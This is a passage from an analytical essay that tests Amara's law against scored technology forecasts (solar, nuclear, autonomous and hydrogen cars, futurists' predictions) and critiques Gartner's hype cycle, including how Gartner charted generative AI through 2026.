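The friction half of Greenstein's argument explains delay persuasively, but it doesn't fully explain bias, because it leaves open why forecasters keep forgetting about friction when Amara's law is so well known in their field. The accumulation half has a different weakness. If nobody in 1995 could have foreseen the commercial internet of 2025, as Greenstein argues, then long-run forecasts should miss by a lot, but not obviously on the low side, since unforeseen trouble is also possible. Most of his long-run examples are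 technologies that succeeded, which makes friction look like only a delay.

Ray Kurzweil proposed another cause in his 2001 essay on accelerating returns. He argued that people extend the recent past in a straight line, which eventually falls far below an exponential curve. That would make long-run forecasts too low for technologies that improve exponentially, such as computing. The argument doesn't apply to other technologies.

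The best evidence about delay comes from economic history, including Paul David's 1990 comparison of computers with electric power. Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920. Early adopters had often just replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let managers lay out the building to suit the work. This layout required new buildings, and owners waited until the old ones wore out. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, four decades after the power station opened.

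David was answering the economist Robert Solow, who had written in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for the next decade.

Part of that lag may come from how productivity is measured. For example, a firm's staff might normally produce 100 units a year. One year they spend a tenth of their time learning new software and redesigning how they work, so they produce 90 units plus a good deal of know-how. Statisticians count only the units, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. Later the know-how lets the same staff produce 110 units, and productivity seems to rise by more than it really has because statisticians didn't count the earlier investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They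 estimated that after adjusting for this hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure.

These studies show that some very important technologies took a long time to have an impact, but they contain little evidence of what people expected. Amara's law is about the gap between expected and actual impact. A forty-year lag supports the law only if people in 1882 forecast a faster impact and people in 1900 forecast a smaller one, and neither study scored forecasts from those years. Electricity and computers were also unusually successful, so they may not be representative of other technologies.

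### Solar power

The International Energy Agency probably has the longest public series of forecasts for a single technology. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* projects the world's energy use decades ahead. A study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for renewable power, especially solar, were far too low.

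In 2010 the agency's main scenario projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. Actual capacity passed that level in early 2015, so the scenario was already too low after about four years. By 2024 capacity was roughly 2,000 gigawatts, about eleven times the projection. The long-run underestimate fits Amara's law, but the early one does not, because the law predicts that short-run forecasts will be too high.

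Commercial analysts also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to top out at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast 124 to 157 gigawatts for 2021 and later raised the range to 160 to 209. Under Amara's law, forecasts over these horizons of one to five years should be too optimistic.

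The agency defends its outlooks as scenarios that show what would happen if governments held to certain policies. Governments kept adding new ones, so the defence is partly fair. But planners and journalists use the scenarios as forecasts, and an assumption that always errs in one direction is a bias even in a scenario.

The agency's shorter forecasts have lately been much better. In October 2025 it expected the year's additions to come close to 600 gigawatts, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), which was not difficult to predict with most of the year over. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the final figure as 605. The agency's long-run outlook of the same year has additions averaging 540 gigawatts a year until 2035. TaiyangNews' *IEA* puts the 2025 increase at nearly 12%, which implies about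 540 gigawatts in 2024. The outlook therefore in effect forecasts no change in yearly additions, and it was about 11% too low in its first year. One year is weak evidence about a ten-year average, particularly when China alone installed close to 370 gigawatts and the agency expects the Chinese market to slow.

Solar forecasts can err in both directions. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extended the exponential growth in solar output and got 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar supplied 2.4% of useful energy in 2024, so it would have to grow about eightfold in three years, and the extrapolation will almost certainly turn out far too high. They compared it with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar reached 16% of the world's *electricity* by 2050. Solar passed 8% of electricity in 2025, so that scenario looks too low.

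### Nuclear power

Nuclear forecasts missed in the other direction by about as much. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast more than 3,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 350. Forecasters had assumed that demand for electricity would keep doubling every ten years, as it had for decades. Growth in demand slowed sharply after 1973, just as reactors were getting more expensive.

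In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy to expect about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, and nuclear plants supplying half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. The United States had just over 50 gigawatts in 1980 and got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 2000. The forecast was a little too low at 18 years and much too high at 38, the reverse of the pattern Amara's law describes.

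The commission's revised forecast for 1980 was much less accurate, even though it had a shorter horizon and five more years of data behind it. Utilities rushed to order reactors in the mid-1960s, and by 1967 the commission had raised its forecast to between 120 and 170 gigawatts, two to three times the eventual total.

### Self-driving and hydrogen cars

Self-driving cars are about as good an example as any of the short-run overestimation that Amara's law describes. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels in commercial fleets by 2021, and a co-founder of Lyft expected most of its rides to be in autonomous cars by the same year. In October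 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the company developing its system. Waymo said in 2018 that by 2022 it would have enough cars for about a million trips a day. In April 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 36,000 a day.

All of these forecasts came from companies with cars, shares or rides to sell, and reporters had no reason to report a cautious engineer's forecast. They show that the public heard forecasts that were too optimistic, but they are weaker evidence that informed people believed them.

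Long-run forecasts are harder to score, since a twenty-year forecast from 2016 can't be checked until 2036. Older forecasts erred in both directions. Norman Bel Geddes, who designed the General Motors exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, wrote in 1940 that the cars of 1960 would correct their drivers' mistakes automatically, which was far too optimistic for a twenty-year forecast. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over, so Levy and Murnane's forecast was too pessimistic over a short horizon.

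Hydrogen cars were a disappointment. In the early 2000s Japan's government set goals of 50,000 fuel-cell vehicles, which make electricity from hydrogen, by 2010 and 5 million by 2020. There were almost none in 2010 and only a few thousand in 2020. Governments set targets partly to encourage people, so some optimism is expected, but both targets were too high, the second by far more vehicles. Friction explains the shortfall. Drivers wouldn't buy the cars without filling stations, nobody would build the stations without drivers, and this problem has not gone away.

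### Studies of many forecasts

Individual cases provide limited evidence about Amara's law because someone has to choose them. Testing it well would require a large set of forecasts, with the direction of the error recorded at each time horizon. No one appears to have published such a test, but several studies have scored many forecasts for accuracy, and parts of them bear on the direction of error.

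The study that comes closest to testing Amara's law is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). They scored forecasts that gave a year for some event, and counted a forecast as a success if it was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite figures from the study showing that about 38% or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those for eleven years or more. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

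The balance between early and late errors is evidence against the view that technologists are always too optimistic. It is ambiguous evidence about Amara's law because it pools forecasts over all horizons. The errors would balance if short-range forecasts gave dates that were too early and long-range forecasts gave dates that were too late, as the law predicts, but also if there were no bias at any horizon. Timing errors can also be measured only for events that have happened, so the comparison leaves out the worst overestimates, the predictions that never come true.

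New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger dataset, from a 2012 report for the US Defense Department by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. Analysts at the Tauri Group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but a model meant to predict which forecasts would succeed did not work. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate on timing. Experts were good at predicting *whether* something would happen but worse at predicting when. This suggests that experts' long-run forecasts are more often wrong about the date of an event than about whether it will happen, but the Tauri results don't show whether the predicted dates tend to be too early or too late.

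Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favorable result for long-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from sources that included a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to score them. Average accuracy was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles.

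Long-range forecasts were right 14% of the time in Fye and colleagues' study and 76% of the time in Kott and Perconti's study of military technology, partly because the two studies scored forecasts differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology existed by 2020 or earlier. If a 1995 forecast predicted a sensor for 2020 and it arrived in 2002, they would count the forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss, since the sensor came 18 years early on a 25-year horizon. Kott and Perconti's rule therefore counts as correct the kind of long-run underestimate that Amara's law predicts.

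Kott and Perconti's study also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. A list of things that will exist can be wrong in only one direction, by including something that doesn't. At least two of their 81 statements could have been wrong in the other direction, because they predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms. A study of mental health care that they cite was better balanced. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and by 2011 five of the eighteen predictions had proved wrong. The design is right, but eighteen forecasts are far too few to establish the direction of forecasting errors.

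The best-known list of forecasts shows the same one-sidedness. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate them and found that fewer than half had come about in time. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts had come true, but fewer than about half had in every other field. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads Kahn and Wiener as expecting 90% to 95% of the list to come true, which would make them very overconfident, although he concedes that their book is vague about how firmly they meant to predict.

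Most of the misses at the 33-year horizon were therefore overestimates. The economist John Kay reached the same view of the Hudson Institute's work by a different method. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argued that a person in 1966 who extrapolated the pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Albright's ratings can hide such underestimates, because "pervasive business use of computers" counts as a hit no matter how far actual use exceeded what Kahn and Wiener had in mind.

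Computing and communications are recurring exceptions to over-optimistic forecasting. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but cites wireless telephones and computers as cases that surprised even their promoters. In the early 1980s consultants told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000, but there were over 100 million. In manufacturing, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that factory integration systems fell short of forecasts in the 1980s, while the internet spread much faster than forecast in the 1990s. People probably remember Amara's law as true because the technologies they use every day are mostly the ones that beat their forecasts.

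Forecasts by famous futurists have longer horizons, but the data are messier. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) covers the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, the charity executive who commissioned the work, reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

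Those scores can't be reliably sorted by horizon, because most of the predictions had no date and the researchers filled in each writer's average horizon. The failed predictions that Karnofsky quotes overestimated progress. For example, Clarke expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983, and Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road by 2014.

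Amara's law is about the impact of technology, which the three writers predicted less accurately than the technology itself. Their predictions purely about what technology could do were right 51% of the time. Subtracting those from the totals leaves predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, and 35% of those were right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same gap in older American predictions, where forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology. It also found that predictions of no change were neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change. If people generally overestimated change, predictions of no change should have been more accurate.

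Ray Kurzweil's record is the hardest to reconcile with the law, because he warned that people underestimate the long run but overestimated it himself, more at twenty years than at ten. Karnofsky reports that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 came true as proved false. Of his 1999 predictions for 2019, more than half were flatly false, and false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls him too aggressive overall. Scorers disagree widely about Kurzweil, however. The writer Dan Luu went through a list of predictions for which admirers claimed 86% accuracy and scored it at 7%.

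The table sets out the direction of the errors, for the forecasts that covered a clear horizon.

| Forecasts | Ten years ahead or less | More than ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *What Amara's law predicts* | *Too high* | *Too low* |
| Energy agency's solar scenario, 2010 | Too low (about 4 years) | Too low (14 years) |
| Extrapolated solar growth, 2015 | | Heading for too high (12 years) |
| US nuclear power, 1962 | | Too low (18 years), too high (38 years) |
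| World nuclear power, mid-1970s | | Too high (about 25 years) |
| Japan's hydrogen car targets, early 2000s | Too high | Too high (nearly 20 years) |
| Company forecasts of self-driving cars, 2012–2018 | Too high (4 or 5 years) | Not yet due |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | | Mostly too high (33 years), except in electronics |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | About half right | Mostly too high (20 years) |

None of the rows shows both halves of the law, partly because few people publish forecasts at two horizons, and partly because these are a handful of cases that other people found interesting enough to write up. Still, if the pattern were as regular as its fame suggests, it should be easy to find a documented technology whose forecasters were too high at five years and too low at twenty. The internet is the natural candidate, with its crash in 2000 and its growth since, but the claim that people underestimated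 it in the long run usually relies on missing forecasts, not low ones. For example, nobody in 1999 forecast the streaming business of 2019.

### Ridley's fifteen years

To its credit, Ridley's column makes a claim that could be proved wrong. He argues that people expect too much of an innovation in the first ten years and too little over twenty, so there must be a point in between when they have it about right, which he puts at 15 years.

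In the worked example, the lines crossed at about year 14 only because the midpoint of the curve was year 15. If the midpoint were year 30, the same forecast would be too high for more than thirty years. A single crossing date would require technologies to develop at similar speeds, but those in the Oxford data developed at different speeds.

The scored forecasts also do not get better around year 15. The success rate in the study by Fye and colleagues falls from 38% or 39% to 14% at the horizons where it should peak under Ridley's rule. The agency's solar scenario was wrong by a factor of eleven after 14 years.

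Ridley's own examples also count against the idea that forecasts are about right at 15 years. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* imagined a worldwide computer network in 1984, and Ridley notes that this looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. By his account, inventors had perfected electric lights, dynamos and motors by 1885, but on David's figures electricity was still driving almost nothing in factories in 1899. Richard Trevithick built a steam locomotive in 1802, and the first public railway to use one opened in 1825.

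The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Ridley presents this as the sort of remark people make after the early hype has died down, but Krugman wrote it during the boom, before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. His forecast was too pessimistic at a horizon of seven years.

Ridley also made a dated forecast about self-driving cars. Writing not long after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, he said he would "almost guarantee" a rash of reports ten years later that the cars were further away than people had thought, and that there were more jobs for drivers than ever. He expected that pessimism to look foolish ten years after that. So far he has been right about the order of events but wrong about the timing. The disappointed articles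 came within about five years, around the time Argo AI closed. By 2025, when his schedule had the pessimism still growing, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

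## The Gartner hype cycle

The hype cycle is close to Amara's law drawn as a curve. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn devised it, and the firm now publishes dozens of charts a year, each showing a group of technologies as dots along the same curve. A dot's position amounts to a forecast. A technology at the peak should disappoint people soon, and one in the trough should recover if it survives. Gartner (2003) said one purpose of the chart was to teach people that most technologies would "inevitably" go through a period of too much enthusiasm and then disappointment.

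### Five stages and two curves

Gartner prints the same explanation of the stages with many of its charts, including Gartner's *2026年中国数字技术与战略技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a Chinese edition.

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
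4. Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters see some benefits, and others work out how to fit the technology to their own organisations.
5. Plateau of Productivity: more users see real benefits, and the technology goes mainstream.

In 2003, Linden and Fenn explained the odd shape of the hype cycle as the sum of two simpler curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of hype, which rises and dies away. The other is an S-curve of the technology's maturity, which starts later and levels off at a ceiling.

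A worked example makes the construction easier to judge. Suppose hype peaks at 100 in year 2 and has mostly faded by year 4. Maturity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60, and t₀ is the year in which it gets halfway there:

height in year t = 100 × e^(−(t − 2)²/2) + 60 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)))

| Year | Never matures | Halfway to maturity in year 6 | Halfway to maturity in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
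| 1 | 61 | 61 | 68 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 116 |
| 3 | 61 | 63 | 91 |
| 4 | 14 | 21 | 57 |
| 5 | 1 | 17 | 54 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 57 |
| 8 | 0 | 53 | 60 |

The middle column shows Gartner's curve, with a peak, a trough around year 5 and a slow recovery. In the last column the technology matures while people are still excited, and the trough almost disappears. Gartner's shape therefore needs a particular delay between hype and maturity, which nothing in the construction guarantees.

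The first two columns matter more to a forecaster. They are nearly identical through year 3, and at year 4 both show a technology that has lost most of its audience. The curve up to that point is the same whether or not the technology later recovers, so predicting a recovery requires looking at the technology itself.

### An axis without a unit

Adding two curves makes sense only if they share a unit. A researcher might measure hype in press articles and maturity in market share, but 400 articles can't be added to 12% of a market. Gartner has never specified how to convert between the two, and the shape of the combined curve depends on that conversion. If the ceiling for maturity in the middle column were 600 instead of 60, the trough would be a brief dip from 111 to 85 on the way up. If it were 6, the curve would fall from 100 to about 3 and then rise slowly to 6, which few people would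 call a recovery.

The label on the vertical axis has also changed. It was "visibility" in 2003, and ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009) reports that the firm was changing it to "expectations". Mark Raskino, the Gartner analyst who announced the change, said in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that visibility is only "a symptom of what is going on" and that the axis really shows people's belief in a technology's future value. The new definition is better because it refers to a single quantity, but it also makes the chart harder to check, since press articles are easy to count and beliefs about future value are not.

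Gartner's analysts use judgement to place each technology on the curve. Gartner says they draw on research, surveys, and conversations with clients and technology suppliers. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, which draws on Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer's examination of the method, describes a list of signs for each stage, such as a public announcement or demonstration at the trigger. Two careful analysts could use such a list and still disagree about where a technology belongs.

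What each dot represents also gives Gartner some leeway. Raskino said that Gartner plots innovations, not products, so it would track mobile commerce but not the iPhone. A category can outlive every product that people once had high hopes for, and Gartner can split, merge or rename its categories.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* shows how loosely a technology's position on the curve relates to anything measurable. Its first stage included autonomic systems (software or machines that manage themselves) and first-principles AI, which builds physical laws into models. Gartner estimated that the first had reached under 1% of its target audience and the second 5% to 20%. Cloud AI services moved backwards along the curve because many new generative services had come to market. Gartner dropped one entry, AI kits for makers and teachers, "due to a lack of hype", and another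 because it fitted better on a different chart. Entries also leave because they have succeeded, as big data did in 2015. Readers can therefore learn very little about how a technology fared from its disappearance, and counting only the technologies that reach the plateau risks survivorship bias.

The chart's horizontal axis is not quite a time scale, and Gartner separately estimates how many years each entry is from mainstream adoption. In 2024, Gartner put composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, at the first stage and less than two years from mainstream adoption, and autonomous vehicles at the fourth stage and five to ten years away. These estimates are the closest thing in the chart to testable forecasts, though some are hard to score. Gartner expected composite AI to be "the standard methodology for developing AI systems" by mid-2026, and reasonable people could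 disagree about whether it is.

The wide range of possible durations further limits the chart. In 2003 Linden and Fenn estimated that a normal technology takes five to eight years to travel the whole curve, a fast-track one two to four years, and a long-fuse one a decade or two. Together, these ranges cover nearly every duration from two to twenty years. Gartner now says in its standard text that technologies often take three to five years, "but some fall off along the way".

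The tracks would still be useful if a forecaster could tell in advance which one a technology was on, and Gartner offers some signs. Fast-track technologies are easy to use, run on equipment people already have and get strong support from several suppliers. Long-fuse technologies need new infrastructure and scarce skills, and they fascinate people long before they work. Generative AI in 2023 had most of the signs on both lists, so the signs didn't show which track it was on.

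### How many technologies complete the curve

The most direct test uses Gartner's own charts. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, tracked 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. On average, the technologies moved 0.23 stages a year. At that speed, a technology would take about 22 years to pass through all five stages, whereas Gartner stated five to eight.

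The 22-year figure is extrapolated from six years of data, but the gap between the observed speed and Gartner's stated speed doesn't depend on the extrapolation. In those six years, a technology would have crossed about four stages at the slow end of Gartner's range and all five at the fast end, whereas the average one crossed 1.4.

The true average time is probably even longer, because averaging speeds gives too little weight to the slowest technologies. If one technology moves 0.40 stages a year and another 0.06, their average speed is 0.23, which implies a time of about 22 years. But the first takes 12.5 years and the second 83, so the average time is 48.

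Gartner could reply that these were long-fuse technologies in a slow industry, where equipment lasts for decades, and the finding may not carry over to software. But a forecaster who applied the normal duration to the 2003 chart would have been badly wrong about most of the technologies on it. The long-fuse label would have helped only if it had been applied beforehand.

Four of the 46 appeared only at the last stage, the plateau. Gartner had never shown them as new, hyped or disappointing before they became established, so their appearance there was no evidence that they had followed the curve.

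Dedehayir and Steinert also reviewed 23 cases published by other researchers. Those researchers had claimed nine as hype cycles, and Dedehayir and Steinert accepted four, or 17% of the 23. The true share among all technologies could easily be lower, because people who study hype tend to pick technologies that were hyped. Dedehayir and Steinert proposed keeping the idea of hype but dropping the fixed curve, and looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies grow and age.

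The cases differ from each other as much as they differ from the curve. In a 2013 paper, Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels, such as a single application and the whole field, affected each other. Gene therapy had a long trough. A patient's death in a 1999 trial set the field back badly, and American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. High-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, still have mostly specialised uses.

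In a 2016 essay, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's emerging-technologies charts since 2000. He found only a handful of technologies, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved along the curve more or less as drawn. Dozens of the 200 or so entries appeared in only one year. Others, such as quantum computing, stayed near the start year after year. Many of the technologies that turned out to matter most were missing from the charts in their early years. The review is one investor's reading of the published charts, done by eye, but it covers computing, the field Gartner knows best, so the poor results can't be explained by a focus on energy technologies.

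In August 2024, *The Economist*'s "Artificial intelligence is losing hype" looked beyond Gartner's charts and traced breakthrough technologies over time. It found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

If 40% of the technologies that enter the trough recover, and these make up 20% of the total, then about half of all the technologies must have entered it. Roughly 20% complete the cycle, 30% fall and don't recover, and 50% never go through a slump, many of them because people adopted them without much fuss.

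| Claim | Share of technologies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the whole cycle | About a fifth | The Economist |
| Published case that fits the cycle | 4 of 23 | Dedehayir and Steinert |
| Recovers after entering the trough | About four in ten | The Economist |

These numbers are rough. Technologies that look dead today may recover later, which would raise the recovery rate, and The Economist probably got a higher rate because it started from breakthroughs. Still, two groups using different collections of cases put the share at about a fifth, well below "most". A forecaster who always predicted that a technology in the trough would recover would do worse than one who always predicted that it would stay there.

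### Advice on timing

Gartner's best defence is that it sells the chart as advice. The firm says the chart helps clients avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late or hanging on too long. In the 2003 version, Gartner printed two slogans beside the curve, advising readers not to join in just because a technology is "in" and not to miss out just because it is "out".

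Advice like this can be good even if most troughs are permanent. Suppose a company buys into every technology that reaches the trough, and four in ten recover. It comes out ahead if its average gain from a success is more than 1.5 times its average loss from a failure (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). Many technologies could meet that condition, since a pilot project is cheap and a successful system lasts for years. The chart would then be useful as a reminder to look again at technologies that others have abandoned.

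But the calculation depends on the recovery rate, which Gartner's chart does not show, and on whether the company can tell when the trough has arrived. The right test would compare firms that followed the chart with similar firms that judged each technology on its merits, but nobody appears to have published one. Raskino told ITWeb in 2009 that the cycle had "already proven itself during the technology depression of 2000 to 2002". The web did follow the curve in those years, but it is only one case, and a very famous one.

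A second defence is theoretical. Shi and Herniman argued in 2023 that academics had neglected the hype cycle because it lacked a theoretical foundation, and tried to build one from expectations. Most of the interesting part of the curve happens before adoption has properly begun, when there are few users and little evidence of performance. Investors and managers therefore have to act on what they believe, and an adoption curve would show almost nothing.

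This is a good reason to study expectations separately, and it makes the rise and fall testable, since researchers can count articles or track share prices. It is less useful for the later slope and plateau, which are claims about use and benefit. A theory of how excitement grows and collapses doesn't explain why a technology should go on to work.

Hype also has effects of its own, which is another point in the chart's favour. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed their names to dotcom names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than the market would explain, and the gain did not depend on how much business a company did online. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* similarly attributes the quick movement of AI technologies through the curve partly to the amount of investment. The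 2024 AI chart lists hype among the drivers of work on quantum AI, because excitement about generative AI had led people to look at other techniques.

If excitement brings in money and engineers, a peak can speed up the progress behind a technology's later recovery, and someone who ignores the hype will miss that. Gartner may also slow progress by placing a technology in the trough, since some of its clients may cancel projects as a result, much as the chipmakers' roadmap changed the pace of the industry it described. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

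### Generative AI on the charts

Generative AI is a good case to follow because Gartner charted its position each year while good data on its use and capability were accumulating. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) traces the early positions on the emerging-technologies chart. The later positions come mostly from Gartner's separate charts for AI and for generative AI.

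| Year | Gartner's placement | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First appearance, in the first stage | Emerging technologies |
| 2021 | Still in the first stage | Emerging technologies |
| 2022 | Absent | Emerging technologies |
| 2023 | Close to the peak | Emerging technologies |
| 2024 | Past the peak, on the edge of the trough | Emerging technologies and AI |
| 2025 | In the trough | AI |
| 2026 | Thirty separate entries, none on the plateau | Generative AI |

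Generative AI was missing from the August 2022 chart, although image generators were already attracting attention. The chart featured the metaverse, digital humans and NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item). Gartner removes technologies from this chart to make room for new ones, so the omission may not have been a judgment of generative AI. A reader who used the chart as a list of things to watch would still have lost sight of the technology three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

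Generative AI was back on the hype cycle in August 2023, near the top. iTnews' *Generative AI hits peak of inflated expectations on Gartner Hype Cycle* reports that Gartner expected transformational benefits within two to five years, or between August 2025 and August 2028. In June 2024, Gartner's AI chart placed generative AI past the peak and two to five years from mainstream adoption. That August, Gartner (2024) attributed the shift to businesses losing some of their excitement about the underlying models and looking for uses that paid.

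Business expectations did fall. Gartner (2025) attributed the decline to the failure of so many trial projects, yet in the same statement forecast that spending on generative AI would grow by 76.4% that year to $644 billion. Gartner's analyst called this a paradox, but it is less of one if expectations and adoption can change independently, as they did for the web in 2001. Most of the forecast spending was on hardware, some of which people would have bought anyway, so the figure overstates demand for generative AI.

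By August 2025 generative AI was in the trough. BigDATAwire (2025) describes stalled projects, messy data and teams without the skills to run what they had built, and reports that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI. Gartner (2025) had shifted its focus to AI-ready data and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and placed both at the peak.

Use of generative AI had kept growing, both in the survey by Bick and his colleagues and in OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which went from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to about 700 million a year later. The decline that The Economist had pointed to was temporary. The share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services had slipped from 5.4% to 4.8% in the Census Bureau's survey by August 2024, but a year later it was about 9%.

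Capability rose faster than use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This time horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Gartner placed generative AI near the peak, and a little over two hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after Gartner announced its 2025 AI chart. The time horizon grew roughly 25-fold while Gartner moved generative AI from the peak into the trough.

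All of this is consistent with Gartner's chart if the vertical axis measures expectations among its corporate clients. But it counts against reading the chart as a picture of how the technology is doing, which is how most people read it. A manager who took "trough" to mean that generative AI had stalled would have been wrong about both the number of users and the quality of the product.

In 2026 generative AI is no longer a single dot on the curve but has its own chart with 30 entries, described by the Digital Today reporter Chi-gyu Hwang. Applications such as coding assistants and video generators were climbing the slope, the protocols that let AI agents communicate were the least mature, and models for a single field, such as medicine or law, were two to five years from mainstream use. None of the 30 had reached the plateau, although more than half of the target market had adopted the applications.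 Gartner's standard definition puts the start of the plateau at about 20% of the target audience. The company can fairly answer that the plateau also requires proven benefits, but then a forecast of "mainstream adoption" and a position on the curve refer to different things.

Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (July 2026) rates large language models the most mature of these technologies and forecasts that assistants like ChatGPT and applications built on generative AI will reach the plateau soon. If they do so by mid-2028, the 2023 forecast will have been right on its own terms. Generative AI will then have gone from first appearance to plateau in about eight years or less, which is within the 2003 normal range but outside the three to five years in Gartner's current text.

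Gartner now has a separate hype cycle for AI agents, covered in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. In October Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money. Only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and more than 60% expected to within two years. A separate Gartner survey found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach, and that about 11% did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025.

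Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a better forecast than any dot on the hype cycle because it has a number and a date, but it lacks a baseline. Companies cancelled many software projects before agents existed. Unless the usual cancellation rate is well below 40%, a correct forecast would show only that companies cancel agent projects about as often as other software projects.

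## "Always thirty years away" and other sayings about predicted dates

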